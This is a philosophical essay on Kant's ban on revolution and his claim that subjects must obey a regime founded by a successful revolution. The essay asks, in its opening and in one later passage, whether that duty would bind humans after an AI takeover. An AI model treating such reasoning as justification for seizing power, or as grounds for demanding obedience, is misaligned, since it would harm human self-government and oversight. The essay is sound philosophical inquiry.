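# Kant on obedience to a regime founded by revolution, and what it implies for rule by AI

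## What is Kant's theory of right, and why does it forbid revolution?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a German philosopher, best known for a moral theory that rests on the freedom and dignity of rational beings. In his political philosophy, he held that subjects never have a right to overthrow their government, however badly it treats them, a doctrine that has troubled admirers of his moral theory ever since. He also held that once a revolution has succeeded, everyone must obey the new government, even though it took power unlawfully. He set out the ban on revolution in *Theory and Practice* (1793) and returned to it in the Doctrine of Right, the first half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797).

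The duty to obey the victors of a revolution raises the question of whether Kant's principles would also require human beings to obey after a successful AI takeover. An AI takeover means one or more AI systems gaining supreme power over human beings without lawful authorisation. This goes further than loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A system can escape control without ruling anybody. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith comes closer with a scenario in which rogue AI systems end up as the dominant actors on the planet, though he excludes voluntary transfers of power. Kant wrote nothing about machines, so the answer has to be worked out from his reasons for the duty, which start with what one person may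 do to another.

### Right and ethics

Kant divides morality into ethics and right. Ethics covers motives as well as actions. Right (in German *Recht*, which also means law and justice) covers only outward conduct between persons, and only duties that others may enforce.

*The Metaphysic of Morals* further limits Right to how one person's free choices affect the free choices of another. A mere wish or need does not count, so someone who refuses to be kind has not violated Right. Purposes do not count either. When a merchant buys goods, whether the purchase is right depends on whether both sides dealt freely, not on whether he will profit. Kant's general principle is that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law.

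Motives are therefore irrelevant to right. A man who is indifferent to his neighbour's freedom, or even wants to infringe it, does no wrong in this sense as long as he does not infringe it. Ethics also requires him to respect that freedom because it is right to do so.

Kant argues that rights may be enforced by coercion. A wrongful act hinders someone's freedom. Force that stops the act hinders that hindrance, so it is consistent with freedom under universal law. In Kant's example, a creditor's right to repayment means that he may have the debtor compelled to pay, not that he may try to make the debtor feel the obligation.

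According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, some scholars derive the principle of Right from the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morals, while others think it stands on its own. On either reading, a duty of Right to obey the state concerns conduct, so a subject who obeys with contempt still fulfills it.

### Freedom as independence

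According to Kant, human beings have exactly one innate right, the right to freedom. He defines freedom as "Independence of the compulsory Will of another", so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone. This right includes a kind of equality, since nobody may bind me to more than I may bind them to in return.

The definition concerns who decides, not welfare. In the 1793 essay, Kant says that a government that treats its subjects as children and decides how they ought to be happy is the greatest despotism conceivable, even if it means well. He thinks no common law could rest on happiness, because people disagree about it and change their minds.

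The innate right protects a person's body and actions, but it does not settle who owns what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an apple. Someone who snatches an apple from my hand interferes with my body, but someone who picks one from a tree I claim while I am away wrongs me only if the tree is mine, which requires everyone else to have a duty to leave it alone. I cannot create that duty just by announcing that the tree is mine, because then my choice alone would restrict everyone else. Kant concludes that only a common will, backed by power, can turn such claims into full property. Until then ownership is provisional, a claim made in anticipation of public law.

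### Two neighbours and a stream

An invented case shows why this leads to the state. Anna and Bruno are farmers in a place without courts, and a stream divides their land. A flood pushes the stream forty metres into Anna's side. Bruno says that the strip between the old bed and the new one is his, because the stream has always been the boundary. Anna says that the strip is still hers, because a flood cannot transfer ownership. Both are sincere, and neither would knowingly take the other's land.

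The farmers also agree that nobody may use another's land without consent, but this principle contains no rule about streams that move. More than one such rule would treat the farmers as equals, and none is in force. Maliks (2023), in *Kant and the French Revolution*, begins his reconstruction with the point that equal freedom leaves many questions of property, contract and family open, and that people have to settle them through law.

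Suppose Anna fences off the disputed strip. She may have the better argument, but Bruno must now keep off the land because she has concluded that he must. Her judgement governs his conduct, while his does not govern hers. If she gives way instead, she lives by Bruno's judgement. They could ask a friend to arbitrate, but either could reject the verdict, and a third farmer who had never agreed to the arbitration could ignore it. Good will does not help, because they still lack a decision that belongs to neither of them.

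Kant calls this condition the state of nature, though he does not claim that it was ever a period of history. It could include families and societies, but it lacks public law and a judge with authority to settle disputes. However well disposed people are, he argues, each will do what seems right to them, so none can be secure against violence from the others.

If Anna and Bruno fight, Kant thinks neither wrongs the other, because each has the same licence to do so. But both do wrong by being willing to stay in a condition where nobody's rights are safe. Maliks describes this as a wrong against law itself, which everyone needs to be free, rather than against any particular person.

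People who cannot avoid one another therefore have a duty to leave the state of nature and enter a civil condition, which is life under public law with a common lawgiver, enforcer and judge. Kant adds that they may force one another to do so. Anna may compel Bruno to accept a court, though not to accept her boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Kant's view with those of the English philosophers Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, for whom people leave the state of nature because each is better off outside it. Kant's duty does not depend on that benefit, so it would bind Bruno even if he were strong enough to win every quarrel.

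### The sovereign, the ruler and the united will

Once the valley has a state, three powers settle the quarrel. The legislature makes a law that a boundary does not move when a stream suddenly changes course. A judge finds that under this law the strip is Anna's. The executive removes Bruno's sheep. Kant compares the three powers to the parts of a syllogism, with the law as the major premise, the command to act under it as the minor premise, and the verdict as the conclusion. He calls the holder of supreme legislative authority the sovereign and the holder of executive power the ruler. The ruler acts under the sovereign's laws, and the sovereign may dismiss the ruler. If the same body makes the laws and carries them out, Kant calls the government despotic.

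Kant thinks Bruno should accept from a legislature what he would not accept from Anna, even if the legislature is no wiser than she is, because legislative power can belong only to the united will of the people. Someone who decides for another person may always wrong them, but when all decide the same thing for each, nobody can complain, because nobody wrongs themselves by their own decision. Bruno loses the strip under a rule that would equally have bound Anna, and he can regard that rule as his own.

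Kant's sovereign holds power as a representative of the people's united will, but can represent them without being elected or asking their permission. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, even a single monarch can do so by legislating from the standpoint of the whole, although Kant thought an elected legislature better. Kant also denied the vote to women, servants and anyone who depended on others for a living, yet he thought that the law both bound and protected them.

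The idea of an original contract holds the sovereign to that standpoint. For Kant, this contract is an idea of reason. He says it need not have been an actual event, though earlier writers had often treated it as one, and that nobody could prove from the records that it took place. It works as a test of laws, because a lawgiver may pass only those to which a whole people could possibly agree. A law that made one class hereditary rulers fails, because those outside the class could not agree to it. A war tax that falls on everyone in proportion passes, even if the taxpayers think the war unnecessary, since for all they know it is unavoidable. The tax fails if the state exempts some landowners and burdens others of the same class.

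The test is easy to pass, since a law can meet it even though the people would reject that law if asked. The test is also meant for the legislator. Subjects may say that a law fails it, but they may not treat the law as void. This is how a theory that starts from freedom comes to forbid revolution.

### The two arguments against revolution

Kant allows no exceptions to the ban, even where the head of state has broken the original contract and let the government act as a tyrant. He meant this, and repeated it four years after the essay in *The Metaphysic of Morals* (6:319–320, by volume and page of the German Academy edition). Maliks quotes Ludwig Heinrich Jakob, who popularised Kant's philosophy in the 1790s and could not believe that Kant meant it. Kant rests the ban mainly on two arguments.

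One argument is that a right to resist the supreme power would contradict its supremacy. The people could have this right only if a public law granted it, but a legislature that authorised resistance to itself would no longer be supreme, and the people would be sovereign over the authority they were subject to. Arntzen (1996), in *Kant on Duty to Oneself and Resistance to Political Authority*, describes the contradiction as a power that is both supreme and not supreme, and a people both subject and not subject. Kant finds the same problem in a constitution that appoints a body to resist the sovereign when the sovereign breaks the law. That body would need at least as much power as the sovereign, and it would have to protect the subjects it called on to resist and judge what was right in each case. It would then be the real supreme power, and the question of who may resist it would arise again.

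Kant thought English history supported his view. After the revolution of 1688 drove out James II, British leaders said that he had abdicated rather than claim a right to depose a king. On Kant's account they had no choice, because a constitution that permitted its own overthrow would contradict itself.

Taken alone, this argument shows at most that a legal order cannot contain a legal right to destroy it, which is less than Kant needs. Defenders of revolution usually claim a moral right that people have whether or not any law grants it, and the French declaration of rights of 1789 did list resistance among the rights of man. Maliks replies on Kant's behalf that a clause in an actual constitution doesn't determine what is morally permissible. That is fair, but the absence of such a clause doesn't determine it either.

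The other argument is broader because it also applies to moral claims. Suppose the people say the sovereign has become a tyrant and the sovereign denies it. If the people decide who is right, they are judges in their own cause. If a third party decides, there is a head above the head of state, which is the contradiction already described. This is the same problem as in Anna and Bruno's quarrel, except that the state is now one of the parties. Like Anna with her fence, a rebel who acts on a private judgement of injustice may be sincere and correct, but still makes everyone else live by that judgement.

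As Maliks explains Kant's reasoning, an act is permissible only if it is compatible with a condition in which public law settles disputes. Resisting the state makes public law depend on one party's private choice, so nobody can have a right to resist. He stresses that this reasoning does not depend on predicting chaos or on assuming that the government is correct. A private person may well understand justice better than the government does, but still lacks the standing to enforce it on everybody else.

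Kant rejects revolutionaries' claim to act for the people, because without a legal procedure there is no way to tell what the people wills, or even who belongs to it. In a footnote to the 1793 essay, written with the French Revolution in mind, he says that a people that has broken with its constitution can act only as factions, not as a commonwealth, and that each faction then wrongs the others.

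An obvious objection is that the sovereign is a judge in his own cause too, and Kant more or less concedes it. He says that somebody must have the last word, and that it can only be whoever controls the final enforcement of public law. His defence has to be that the sovereign's judgement is at least public, since it comes from an office that represents everyone, whereas the rebel's is private. That defence is good against a rebel who dislikes a tax, but much weaker where the sovereign has stopped representing anybody, and some of Kant's own followers pressed him on this point. Johann Benjamin Erhard, one of the German republicans whom Maliks discusses, wrote that a command contrary to reason is no law at all but "the speech of a fool or the threat of a robber". Writers of this school could accept that nobody may resist a state, while denying that a tyranny was still a state. Kant's own use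 of the term "barbarism" for force without law or freedom suggests that he saw the difference.

Kant puts more effort into answering Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbook he used for his lectures on natural law. Achenwall thought that an actual contract obliged the people to obey in return for the ruler's care for public prosperity, and that they could dethrone him if enduring his injustices became more dangerous than taking up arms. Kant objects that there was no such contract, and that prosperity is an unworkable standard because ruler and subjects will always disagree about it. He also denies that a good outcome justifies a revolt. He says that the Swiss, the Dutch and the British did the greatest degree of wrong by revolting, even though they won admired constitutions that way. He adds that if they had failed, readers of history would think that their leaders deserved to be executed.

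Kant still holds that the people have rights against the head of state. Here he disagrees with Hobbes, who held that a head of state can do a citizen no injustice. The people cannot give up these rights, but they may not use force to secure them. Citizens may publish their objections, and a parliament may refuse some of the executive's demands, but only the sovereign may change the constitution, through reform.

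## What does Kant say subjects owe a regime that a revolution has set up?

Kant denies that subjects may ever resist their government, but he holds that if rebels overthrow it, subjects must obey the new one. Once a revolution has succeeded and founded a new constitution, he writes in the Doctrine of Right, "the unlawfulness of its beginning" does not release subjects from adapting to the new order as good citizens, and they may not refuse honourable obedience to the authority that has gained power in this way (6:322–323; quoted from William Hastie's English translation, *Kant's Philosophy of Law*).

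### What the sentence commits Kant to

The duty to obey the new regime begins only when the revolution has succeeded and a new constitution exists. Subjects do not yet owe it to rebels who hold the capital but have set up no government. Kant also writes that the unlawful beginning "cannot release" subjects, which implies that they already had an obligation. That obligation was always to obey whoever held supreme authority, and after the revolution somebody else holds it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, subjects owe the new regime as much obedience as they owed the old one, because the new regime is now in fact a state authority.

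Kant wants subjects to obey *ehrlich*, which Hastie translates as "honourably" and which also means "honestly". He is probably ruling out complying in public while plotting in private. He can't be asking subjects to admire their new rulers, since duties of Right concern outward conduct. Kant also describes the new authority as having *Gewalt*. Hastie's translation has it attaining "the power in the State", while in the version quoted in Beck's *Kant and the Right of Revolution* (1971) it "now possesses authority". *Gewalt* can mean power, authority or plain force, so this sentence alone does not settle how much more than force a new regime needs.

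People who call a regime legitimate may mean that it came to power lawfully, that its subjects must obey it now, or that its form of government is as it should be. Kant denies that a revolutionary regime has a lawful origin, and in the same sentence he affirms its present authority. He does not say that its constitution is just. Elsewhere in the book he says that a constitution may have "great defects and coarse errors" and that resisting it is still a punishable offence. A subject can therefore believe that the new government should never have come to power and that its constitution is bad, and still owe it obedience. If the principle covered a regime that an AI had set up, people who obeyed it would likewise not be conceding that the takeover was lawful or right.

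The sentence applies a wider rule, which Kant states a few pages earlier (6:319): everyone has a duty to obey the existing legislative power, "be its origin what it may". He thinks it is pointless or even dangerous for people who already live under public law to ask whether their state began with a contract or with force. He expected the answer to be force. In *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, the first appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argues that no individual can unite everybody's will, so in practice only force can start a state, and public law comes later. He therefore did not think a violent beginning made revolutionary regimes unusual.

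### Rebels who win

In the 1793 essay, Kant considers how people would have judged the Swiss, Dutch and British rebels in hindsight if they had failed. He says the result of an action usually sways our judgement of whether it was right, although results are uncertain and the principles of right are constant. Success therefore doesn't make a rebellion right, but it does change who governs, and so whom the subjects must obey.

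Kant even allows that a revolt may do no injustice to a ruler who has broken a specific agreement with the people. His example is the Joyeuse Entrée, a medieval charter in which the Duke of Brabant promised not to make war or raise taxes without consulting his subjects. The rebels still do wrong, in Kant's view, because if everyone acted as they do, no constitution would be secure.

The appendix to *Perpetual Peace* has the closest parallel to the sentence of 1797. Kant says there that if a bad constitution provokes a violent revolution, and the revolution produces a more lawful constitution, nobody may then lead the people back to the old one (8:372–373). But he adds that while the revolution lasted, anyone who took part in it, openly or secretly, justly incurred a rebel's punishment.

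If Bruno joins a rising against the valley's council in March and the council catches him in April, then on Kant's view it may punish him as a rebel. But if the rising wins in May and its leaders set up a new council with laws and courts, Anna, who stood by the old council, must pay her taxes to the new one. She may still think that Bruno did wrong in March, and Kant would agree with her, but she must not work to bring the old council back.

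In 1795 Kant wrote about revolutions that improve the constitution. In 1797 he dropped that condition, so the duty to obey seems to hold even if the revolution has made things worse. A note to the 1795 appendix supports this reading. In it he says that people must let an unjust system of public law stand until it is ripe for reform, because a legal constitution that is right "to only a low degree" is better than none. This reasoning covers a bad system only if it is still a legal order.

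Kant saw how a usurper might exploit such a doctrine. In the same appendix he lists the maxims of unscrupulous politicians, beginning with *fac et excusa* (act first and make excuses later). The usurper seizes power when he can, knowing that he will find it easier to justify himself afterwards, especially where the supreme power is also the lawgiver whom everyone must obey without argument. Kant's own sovereign fits that description fairly well. Kant calls the maxim a sophism, so the usurper cannot cite his subjects' duty as a defence of what he did. But this offers the subjects little help, because Kant wants to put an end to the sophism, "if not to the injustice it protects".

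### The dethroned monarch

In the Doctrine of Right, Kant says that if a ruler removed by revolution returns to private life as a citizen, nobody may call him to account for how he governed, let alone punish him. As sovereign he was the source of the law, so whatever he did in that role counts as outwardly rightful. Beck concludes that the ruler could do no punishable wrong under the old constitution, so the new government has nothing to try him for.

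This is why the trials of Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France horrified Kant. He thought that executing a king by legal process was worse than assassinating him. People who murder a king because they fear his return make an exception to a law they otherwise accept, whereas people who put him on trial adopt the principle that subjects may judge their sovereign. Kant says this principle would make it impossible to restore an overthrown state. Maliks notes that the French revolutionaries were right to see Louis as a threat. On his reading, Kant would have preferred them to kill the king without a pretence of law and plead necessity, which Kant regarded as at most an excuse.

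The dethroned ruler may instead go into exile and try to regain his throne by secretly stirring up a counter-revolution or getting help from foreign powers. Kant says that if he does, "his Rights remain", because the rebellion that drove him out was unjust. So the subjects must obey the new regime even though their former ruler keeps a right to the throne.

Two years earlier Kant had apparently ruled this out. In *Perpetual Peace* (8:382–383) he tests claims of right by asking whether a person could announce the maxim behind them without defeating his own purpose. Would-be rebels fail because they have to keep their plans secret, while the head of state passes because he can openly threaten to execute the leaders of any revolt. Kant adds that if the revolt succeeds, the former head of state becomes a subject again and may not start a revolt to restore himself, though nobody may call him to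 account for his past rule.

The two passages are consistent if the ruler's duty to obey depends on whether he stays. In 1795 Kant writes about a ruler who has become a subject and must obey like any other. In 1797 he contrasts that ruler with one who refuses to become a subject and leaves. The exile never enters the new civil condition, so its laws do not bind him as they bind the people at home. The secret counter-revolution is a problem for this reading because it needs accomplices inside the country, who are subjects with a duty to obey. It also plainly fails Kant's own test, since a secret plot would fail if it were announced.

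It would ease this difficulty if "his Rights remain" meant only that the rebels' wrong did not extinguish the ruler's title, not that he may pursue it by any means available. Likewise, a man can still own a stolen horse without having a right to break into the stable where the thief's customer keeps it. But Kant says the exile's rights remain if he prefers to fight for his throne, which sounds more like permission to try than a remark about title.

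Kant may also have had different rulers in mind in 1795 and 1797. The 1795 passage is about an alleged tyrant, and it says that deposing a tyrant does him no injustice. In 1797 Kant derives the exile's right from the injustice of the rebellion, so a tyrant who had suffered no injustice could hardly claim it. Yet Kant does not limit the right to good kings, and his ban on revolution leaves nobody in the country with the authority to say which kings were tyrants. He could also have changed his mind, though he does not say so. The distinction between staying and leaving is the best of these solutions because Kant draws it himself, although it does not explain the secret plot.

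Ordinary subjects who want the old ruler back may not join his plot, because they owe the new regime honest obedience. (It is harder to say whether a people that had itself been sovereign could claim the exile's right.) Kant also asks whether foreign powers may form an alliance to restore a dethroned monarch, but he postpones the question to his discussion of the right of nations. *Perpetual Peace* suggests an answer. Its fifth preliminary article, one of the rules meant to clear the way for a lasting peace, forbids states to interfere by force in one another's constitution or government. If that rule applies here, neither subjects nor foreign powers may help the exile enforce his right.

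### Counter-revolution in France

These were practical questions when Kant published the Doctrine of Right. The French had executed Louis XVI in January 1793. His exiled brothers claimed the throne for the Bourbon family, and several European monarchies were at war with the republic. Prussia, where Kant lived, had made peace with France in 1795, and Maliks says this treaty inspired *Perpetual Peace*.

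Kant's principle told against restoring the old order. A royalist in Lyon owed obedience to the republic, however criminal its beginning. If the republic had a more lawful constitution than the old monarchy, as Kant believed of republics in general, nobody could rightly lead the French back. Under the fifth preliminary article, the monarchies could not rightly do it for them. Beck concludes that Kant aimed his denial of a right of revolution at the counter-revolutionaries and the Bourbons rather than at the Estates General of 1789 and the governments that followed it. (Kant had a separate argument that Louis had already lost his sovereignty in 1789.)

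Beck worries that this would let Kant oppose every future revolution while accepting all the successful ones of the past, and that "revolution" would in effect mean "restoration". Beck calls this time-serving dishonesty and would rather find another explanation. There is some reason to clear Kant of the charge. He said that the Dutch and the British had done wrong, although their revolts had succeeded long before. His principle would also have required republicans to obey the Bourbons if they retook France and founded a government, as they did in 1814, ten years after Kant's death.

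Others have suspected that Kant wrote the ban on revolution to satisfy the Prussian censor. The editor of the journal that published the 1793 essay was relieved by it, and told Kant that it disproved a rumour that Kant had come out in favour of the French Revolution. Beck does not believe that Kant was pretending, because Kant had responded to trouble with the censor in 1792 with silence, and had once told the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn that he would never say anything he did not believe. The duty to obey a revolutionary regime is further evidence of his sincerity, since a writer who wanted only to please a king had no need to add that French royalists must obey a republic.

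According to Maliks, Kant tried to reassure the Prussian authorities that they had nothing to fear from a republican France, since republics tend to be peaceful, and argued that they should not treat its sympathisers as enemies of the state. He also kept to his own rule against interference. When a Prussian diplomat tried to arrange a correspondence between him and Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, the chief theorist of the events of 1789, Kant declined because he thought it improper to meddle in another country's politics.

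### What subjects may still refuse

Under a revolutionary regime, as under any other, Kant holds that subjects may still complain publicly and a parliament may still refuse the government's demands. In the 1793 essay, he calls freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights. He reasons that subjects must assume their ruler means them no injustice, so any injustice they suffer must come from error or ignorance, and a ruler who silences his critics cannot learn what he needs to put right. That assumption is hard to make about rulers who have just taken power by force.

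Subjects may object to the regime's taxes, but they may not oppose the regime on the ground that it seized power. Kant says that people may be punished for publicly inquiring into how a government acquired its power if they mean to cast doubt on it or oppose it. He allows people to reason about how a government came to power, and he himself condemned several successful revolutions in print. But a pamphlet urging readers to disobey the new government because it seized power would be a crime.

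The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets a parliament's power of refusal as a power to refuse money. Kant says that if a parliament never uses this power, it is a sure sign that the people are corrupt, their representatives venal and the government despotic. He says the members of parliaments in his day wanted posts in the army, the navy and the civil service for themselves and their families, and were more willing to serve a minister's interests than to oppose him. Parliamentary refusal is a check only if the new constitution includes a parliament, and Kant does not make that a condition of the duty to obey. Maliks points out that individuals may also leave the country.

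Kant makes one exception to the duty to obey. In an appendix to the Doctrine of Right, he says that we must obey the authority that has power over us in everything that does not conflict with "inner morality" (6:371; Hastie's translation has only "morality"). He was replying to a reviewer, Friedrich Bouterwek, who had called the duty to obey any established power a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant does not explain "inner morality".

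Beck collects other passages that suggest what Kant had in mind. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant discusses Henry VIII's attempt to get a false witness against Anne Boleyn. In his book on religion, he discusses the saying that we ought to obey God rather than men. H. S. Reiss took this as evidence that Kant sometimes justified trying to overthrow a government. Beck thinks it justifies passive disobedience at most, and only when the law commands something evil in itself. Kant went further in an unpublished note, where he allowed a people to rebel in cases that "cannot at all come forward in a civil union", such as assassination or the enforcement of a religion. But he left that exception out of his published work, where he calls the ban on resistance absolute, so the note is weak evidence for his settled view.

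So the exception most plausibly covers what the state orders a subject to do, not injustice that he merely suffers. A man whom the state taxes unfairly must pay, but if it orders him to give false evidence, he must refuse and then bear the punishment without fighting back. Many cases are less clear. If the new regime tells a clerk to list its opponents, he can comply without lying or directly hurting anyone, and Kant gives no test for whether he may refuse. But the exception cannot apply to a regime merely because of how it began. If obeying a government that had seized power were immoral in itself, the subjects of every revolutionary regime could refuse to obey, and the duty Kant lays down at 6:322–323 would bind nobody.

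## Why should an unlawful beginning not cancel the duty to obey?

In February 1797 Friedrich Bouterwek anonymously reviewed Kant's Doctrine of Right in a Göttingen journal. He thought the book a real gain for its subject, but he called one of its doctrines "this most paradoxical of all paradoxes". He complained that, according to Kant, the mere idea of a sovereign should oblige me to obey anyone who sets himself up as my master, without my asking who gave him the right to command. Kant quoted the complaint in the appendix to the book's second edition and tried to answer it.

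Bouterwek also argued that reason may show that there has to be a sovereign, but it can't show that some particular man, whom we know of only from experience, is that sovereign. He thought Kant had treated these two claims as one.

### Kant's reply to Bouterwek

Kant admits that his view is paradoxical. He defends it (6:371–372) with a distinction from his theory of knowledge between ideas and objects of experience. An idea, in his technical sense, is a concept of pure reason to which nothing in experience fully corresponds. A perfect civil constitution is such an idea. Actual peoples living under laws and rulers are objects of experience, and all of them fall short of it. Kant holds that a civil constitution nevertheless exists wherever laws unite a people under a supreme will, and that its faults do not give subjects a right to resist it.

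No teacher has ever drawn a perfect circle on a blackboard, and pupils who refused to work with any circle until they saw a perfect one would never learn geometry. Similarly, people who would obey only a perfect constitution would never live under one. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, go further and argue that for Kant we need the idea of the state to recognise anything as law. Without it, an observer in the valley who saw a man in a robe talking and a man in uniform leading away Bruno's sheep would have no reason to call this a verdict and its enforcement.

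The comparison also shows a weakness in the reply. A badly drawn circle is still a circle, but some figures are not circles at all. Kant explains why subjects must put up with a defective constitution, but this does not settle whether a particular group of armed men has established a constitution in the first place. He also moves rather quickly from faults in how a state is organised to faults in how its rulers came to power. About the latter he says only that the existing power already has the right to legislate, so a subject may argue about its origin but may not set himself up as a rival lawgiver.

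Kant can answer Bouterwek's point of logic while granting that reason alone doesn't identify the sovereign. He says elsewhere in the book that the idea of a sovereign has to take physical form in a person before it can affect the people's will (6:338). A duty to look after one's parents is no weaker for depending on a fact about birth to identify them. For Kant, the sovereign is likewise identified by a fact, namely who actually holds supreme legislative power.

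Bouterwek could object that parents, unlike usurpers, do not usually seize their authority by force. He had asked who gave the new master his right, and Kant in effect answers that nobody could have, because only the people could give it and, according to Kant, their will is not unified by nature. It becomes unified only when a supreme power brings everyone under the same law.

### The argument from judgement

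Kant does not set out step by step why the duty to obey survives an unlawful beginning. The passage that comes closest is 6:318–319, a few pages before the sentence on successful revolutions. It concerns the supreme power's title, meaning its right to rule, and yields this argument:

1. Only a people united under a common legislative will can judge with authority whether the supreme power has a good title.
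2. Only a supreme power that legislates for a people unites it in this way.
3. For people who live under public law, that supreme power is the present head of state.
4. So the people can judge only as the present head of state wills.
5. So subjects may not refuse to obey on the ground that the present head of state has a bad title.

Kant says that the origin of the supreme power is "practically inscrutable" to its subjects. He means that subjects have no standing to release one another from the law by judging how the regime began, even if they know the facts. Everyone in Paris in 1793, for example, knew how the republic had begun. A historian in another country could still conclude that the regime came to power by crime. Kant says later (6:339) that nobody can discover how the earliest states began, since savages kept no record of submitting to law, but that is a separate point about evidence.

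The argument leaves two things unproved. Step 3 assumes that the new rulers have already united the people under law, which an opponent of the regime may deny. Steps 1 to 4 also imply that subjects cannot declare the title good any more than they can declare it bad, so the argument removes one excuse for disobedience without giving anyone a reason to obey. Kant thinks people have such a reason because they have a duty to live under public law, but that duty comes from outside this argument.

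### The argument from dissolution

That duty is central to another argument, which one can assemble from passages that Kant leaves apart:

1. An insurrection that overthrows a constitution dissolves it rather than altering it.
2. The old original contract then has no further influence, and the people need a new one.
3. People who cannot avoid one another and have no civil condition must enter one, and may force one another to do so.
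4. The new regime offers a civil condition, and no other is available.
5. So everyone must enter it and obey, however it began.

Kant states the first two premises at 6:339–340, where he says that a people could pass to a better constitution this way only by "palingenesis", or rebirth, not metamorphosis. The third is the duty to leave the state of nature, which he states at 6:307 and 312. The fourth is not in his text, and he never uses the other three to explain why subjects must obey a revolutionary regime. He writes about dissolution to show how destructive an insurrection is.

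The texts support the argument from judgement better than the argument from dissolution. Kant places it in the same discussion as the duty to the new regime, and he returns to it when he answers Bouterwek. It also fits the phrase "cannot release", which implies that the obligation continues, whereas in the argument from dissolution the old obligation ends and a new one starts. If the old contract no longer has any influence, it is also hard to see what the dethroned monarch's surviving rights could rest on.

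But the argument from dissolution explains why subjects should transfer their obedience to the rebels instead of keeping it for the government the rebels drove out, which the argument from judgement does not. Its weak point is the fourth premise. After a revolution, people could restore the old constitution, or call an assembly and write a third one. The duty to enter a civil condition does not by itself require them to enter the one the victors have prepared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that any state embodies the general legislative will better than no state, but this does not favour one possible state over another.

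Kant's best answer is that once one authority is making laws and settling disputes, a person who holds out for a different one is again acting on private judgement. If everyone else in the valley has accepted a court, Anna may not reject it just because she would have preferred another. This answer relies partly on the argument from judgement, so the two arguments are stronger together. Subjects have a duty to live under public law, and they may not exempt themselves from the existing law because they judge that its rulers have no right to rule.

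Neither argument depends on who the new rulers are. If the arguments are sound, the violence and unlawfulness of an AI takeover would not by themselves release anyone from the duty to obey. Anyone who denies the duty would have to argue that the resulting regime does not unite a people under law, or that an AI cannot be a sovereign.

### Does Kant turn might into right?

Suppose a gang seizes the palace and proclaims a constitution, and within days its courts are sitting. On Kant's account, everyone now has a duty to obey. Only successful force seems to have produced that duty. If so, Kant has merely restated the right of the stronger in other terms.

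Kant's defenders can reply that power may be necessary for authority without being its source. A judge has to be alive to give a verdict, but his being alive is not what makes the verdict binding. Likewise, a government needs power because it cannot give people the security of a civil condition without enforcing its laws, but people's obligation to obey it comes from their duty to live under common laws.

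Kant saw the difference early on. In notes on a textbook by Alexander Baumgarten, which Capps and Rivers quote, he contrasts public right as the ground of the supreme power with the supreme power as the ground of public right, and calls the second "Leviathan", after Hobbes's book. In the Doctrine of Right he says that even if a legislator made all external laws, a natural law would first have to establish the legislator's authority (6:224). Klein (2021), in *Kant on Legal Positivism and the Juridical State*, reports that the legal philosopher Robert Alexy sees this natural law as a counterpart to Hans Kelsen's basic norm, except that Kelsen's norm is only something we presuppose in order to know the law, while Kant's is a command of practical reason.

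The wording of the appendix is less clear. In Hastie's translation, Kant describes the principle that troubled Bouterwek as one that "founds a right upon the fact of occupation as its condition", which uses the language of grounds and conditions at once. So the case for distinguishing the two has to come from the rest of Kant's theory.

A robber with a gun has power over me but no authority, because he is not setting up a law for me and my neighbours. Rulers also have duties that force alone could not give them. Kant says that the spirit of the original contract obliges them to bring their way of governing into line with a pure republic, gradually if they cannot do it at once (6:340). He gives nobody the power to enforce this duty, but he can still say that rulers have failed in it.

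It is less clear that the distinction helps a subject decide whom to obey. Kant does not allow her to use the regime's title as a reason to disobey, and he holds that the sovereign alone decides whether a law passes the test of the original contract. If she has only the regime's power to go on, she will obey the same people whether power is the condition of their authority, as Kant thinks, or its ground, as a believer in the right of the stronger thinks.

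She can, however, observe more than the new rulers' power, including whether they publish laws and maintain courts or only issue threats. Kant requires laws that unite a people, so published laws and working courts are evidence of authority in a way that a display of force is not. The distinction between authority and force matters in practice only if she may judge for herself whether she lives under a legal order. Maliks argues in *Kant, the State, and Revolution* (2013) that people have a moral responsibility to make this judgement, because very tyrannical regimes do not qualify as states. Kant's ban on questioning a regime's title need not rule this out, because asking whether a regime is a legal order is different from asking whether its founders had the right to found it.

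Kant's treatment of stolen property suggests how an unlawful beginning might stop mattering. In an example that Klein discusses, someone steals a horse and sells it at a public market. In the state of nature, the owner could reclaim it from the buyer. In a civil condition, the buyer keeps it if he followed the market's rules, because a judge must be able to decide readily who owns what, and could not if every title depended on an unbroken chain of honest sales. The same reasoning may apply to constitutions, which rarely have an unbroken history of lawful acts behind them.

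The parallel gives a good reason to uphold the marriages, sales and court judgements made in reliance on the new regime, but a much weaker reason to leave the usurper in power. The buyer in the market is innocent, and the rule that protects him was in force before he bought the horse. The usurper is in the thief's position, and no earlier public law gave him title to what he seized.

### The positivist reading and its critics

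Legal positivists hold that whether a rule is law depends on its source, such as enactment by a legislature, not on whether it is just. Waldron (1999), in *Kant's positivism*, starts from the fact that people who live together disagree about justice. His example is a parent who wants to leave a child out of a will. Some citizens say the parent may dispose of the property as he or she likes, and others say the welfare of dependants matters more. They can keep disagreeing, but the community needs one position to uphold. Klein calls Waldron's reading a normative positivism, because it gives moral reasons for having positive law and obeying it.

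This reading explains well why Kant is indifferent to how a regime began. A disinherited son needs to know what the law of inheritance is now. If he could challenge that law by showing that the legislature's predecessors had seized power, anyone could challenge any law they disliked in the same way, and the community would again have no settled position. But the need for a settled position does not determine whose position people should accept when more than one body offers to settle the law, since the government in exile may also have a clear law of inheritance.

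Capps and Rivers reject positivism as a reading of Kant. They argue that positivism reduces law to psychology and behaviour, while Kant sees actual legal institutions as attempts, often poor ones, to realise a moral idea. Klein reports a more specific objection from Alexy, who takes Kant's exception for commands that conflict with inner morality to mean that extreme injustice is not law. Alexy also cites Kant's view that a contract to give up all one's freedom is void, because anyone who made it would cease to be a person who could owe anything under it.

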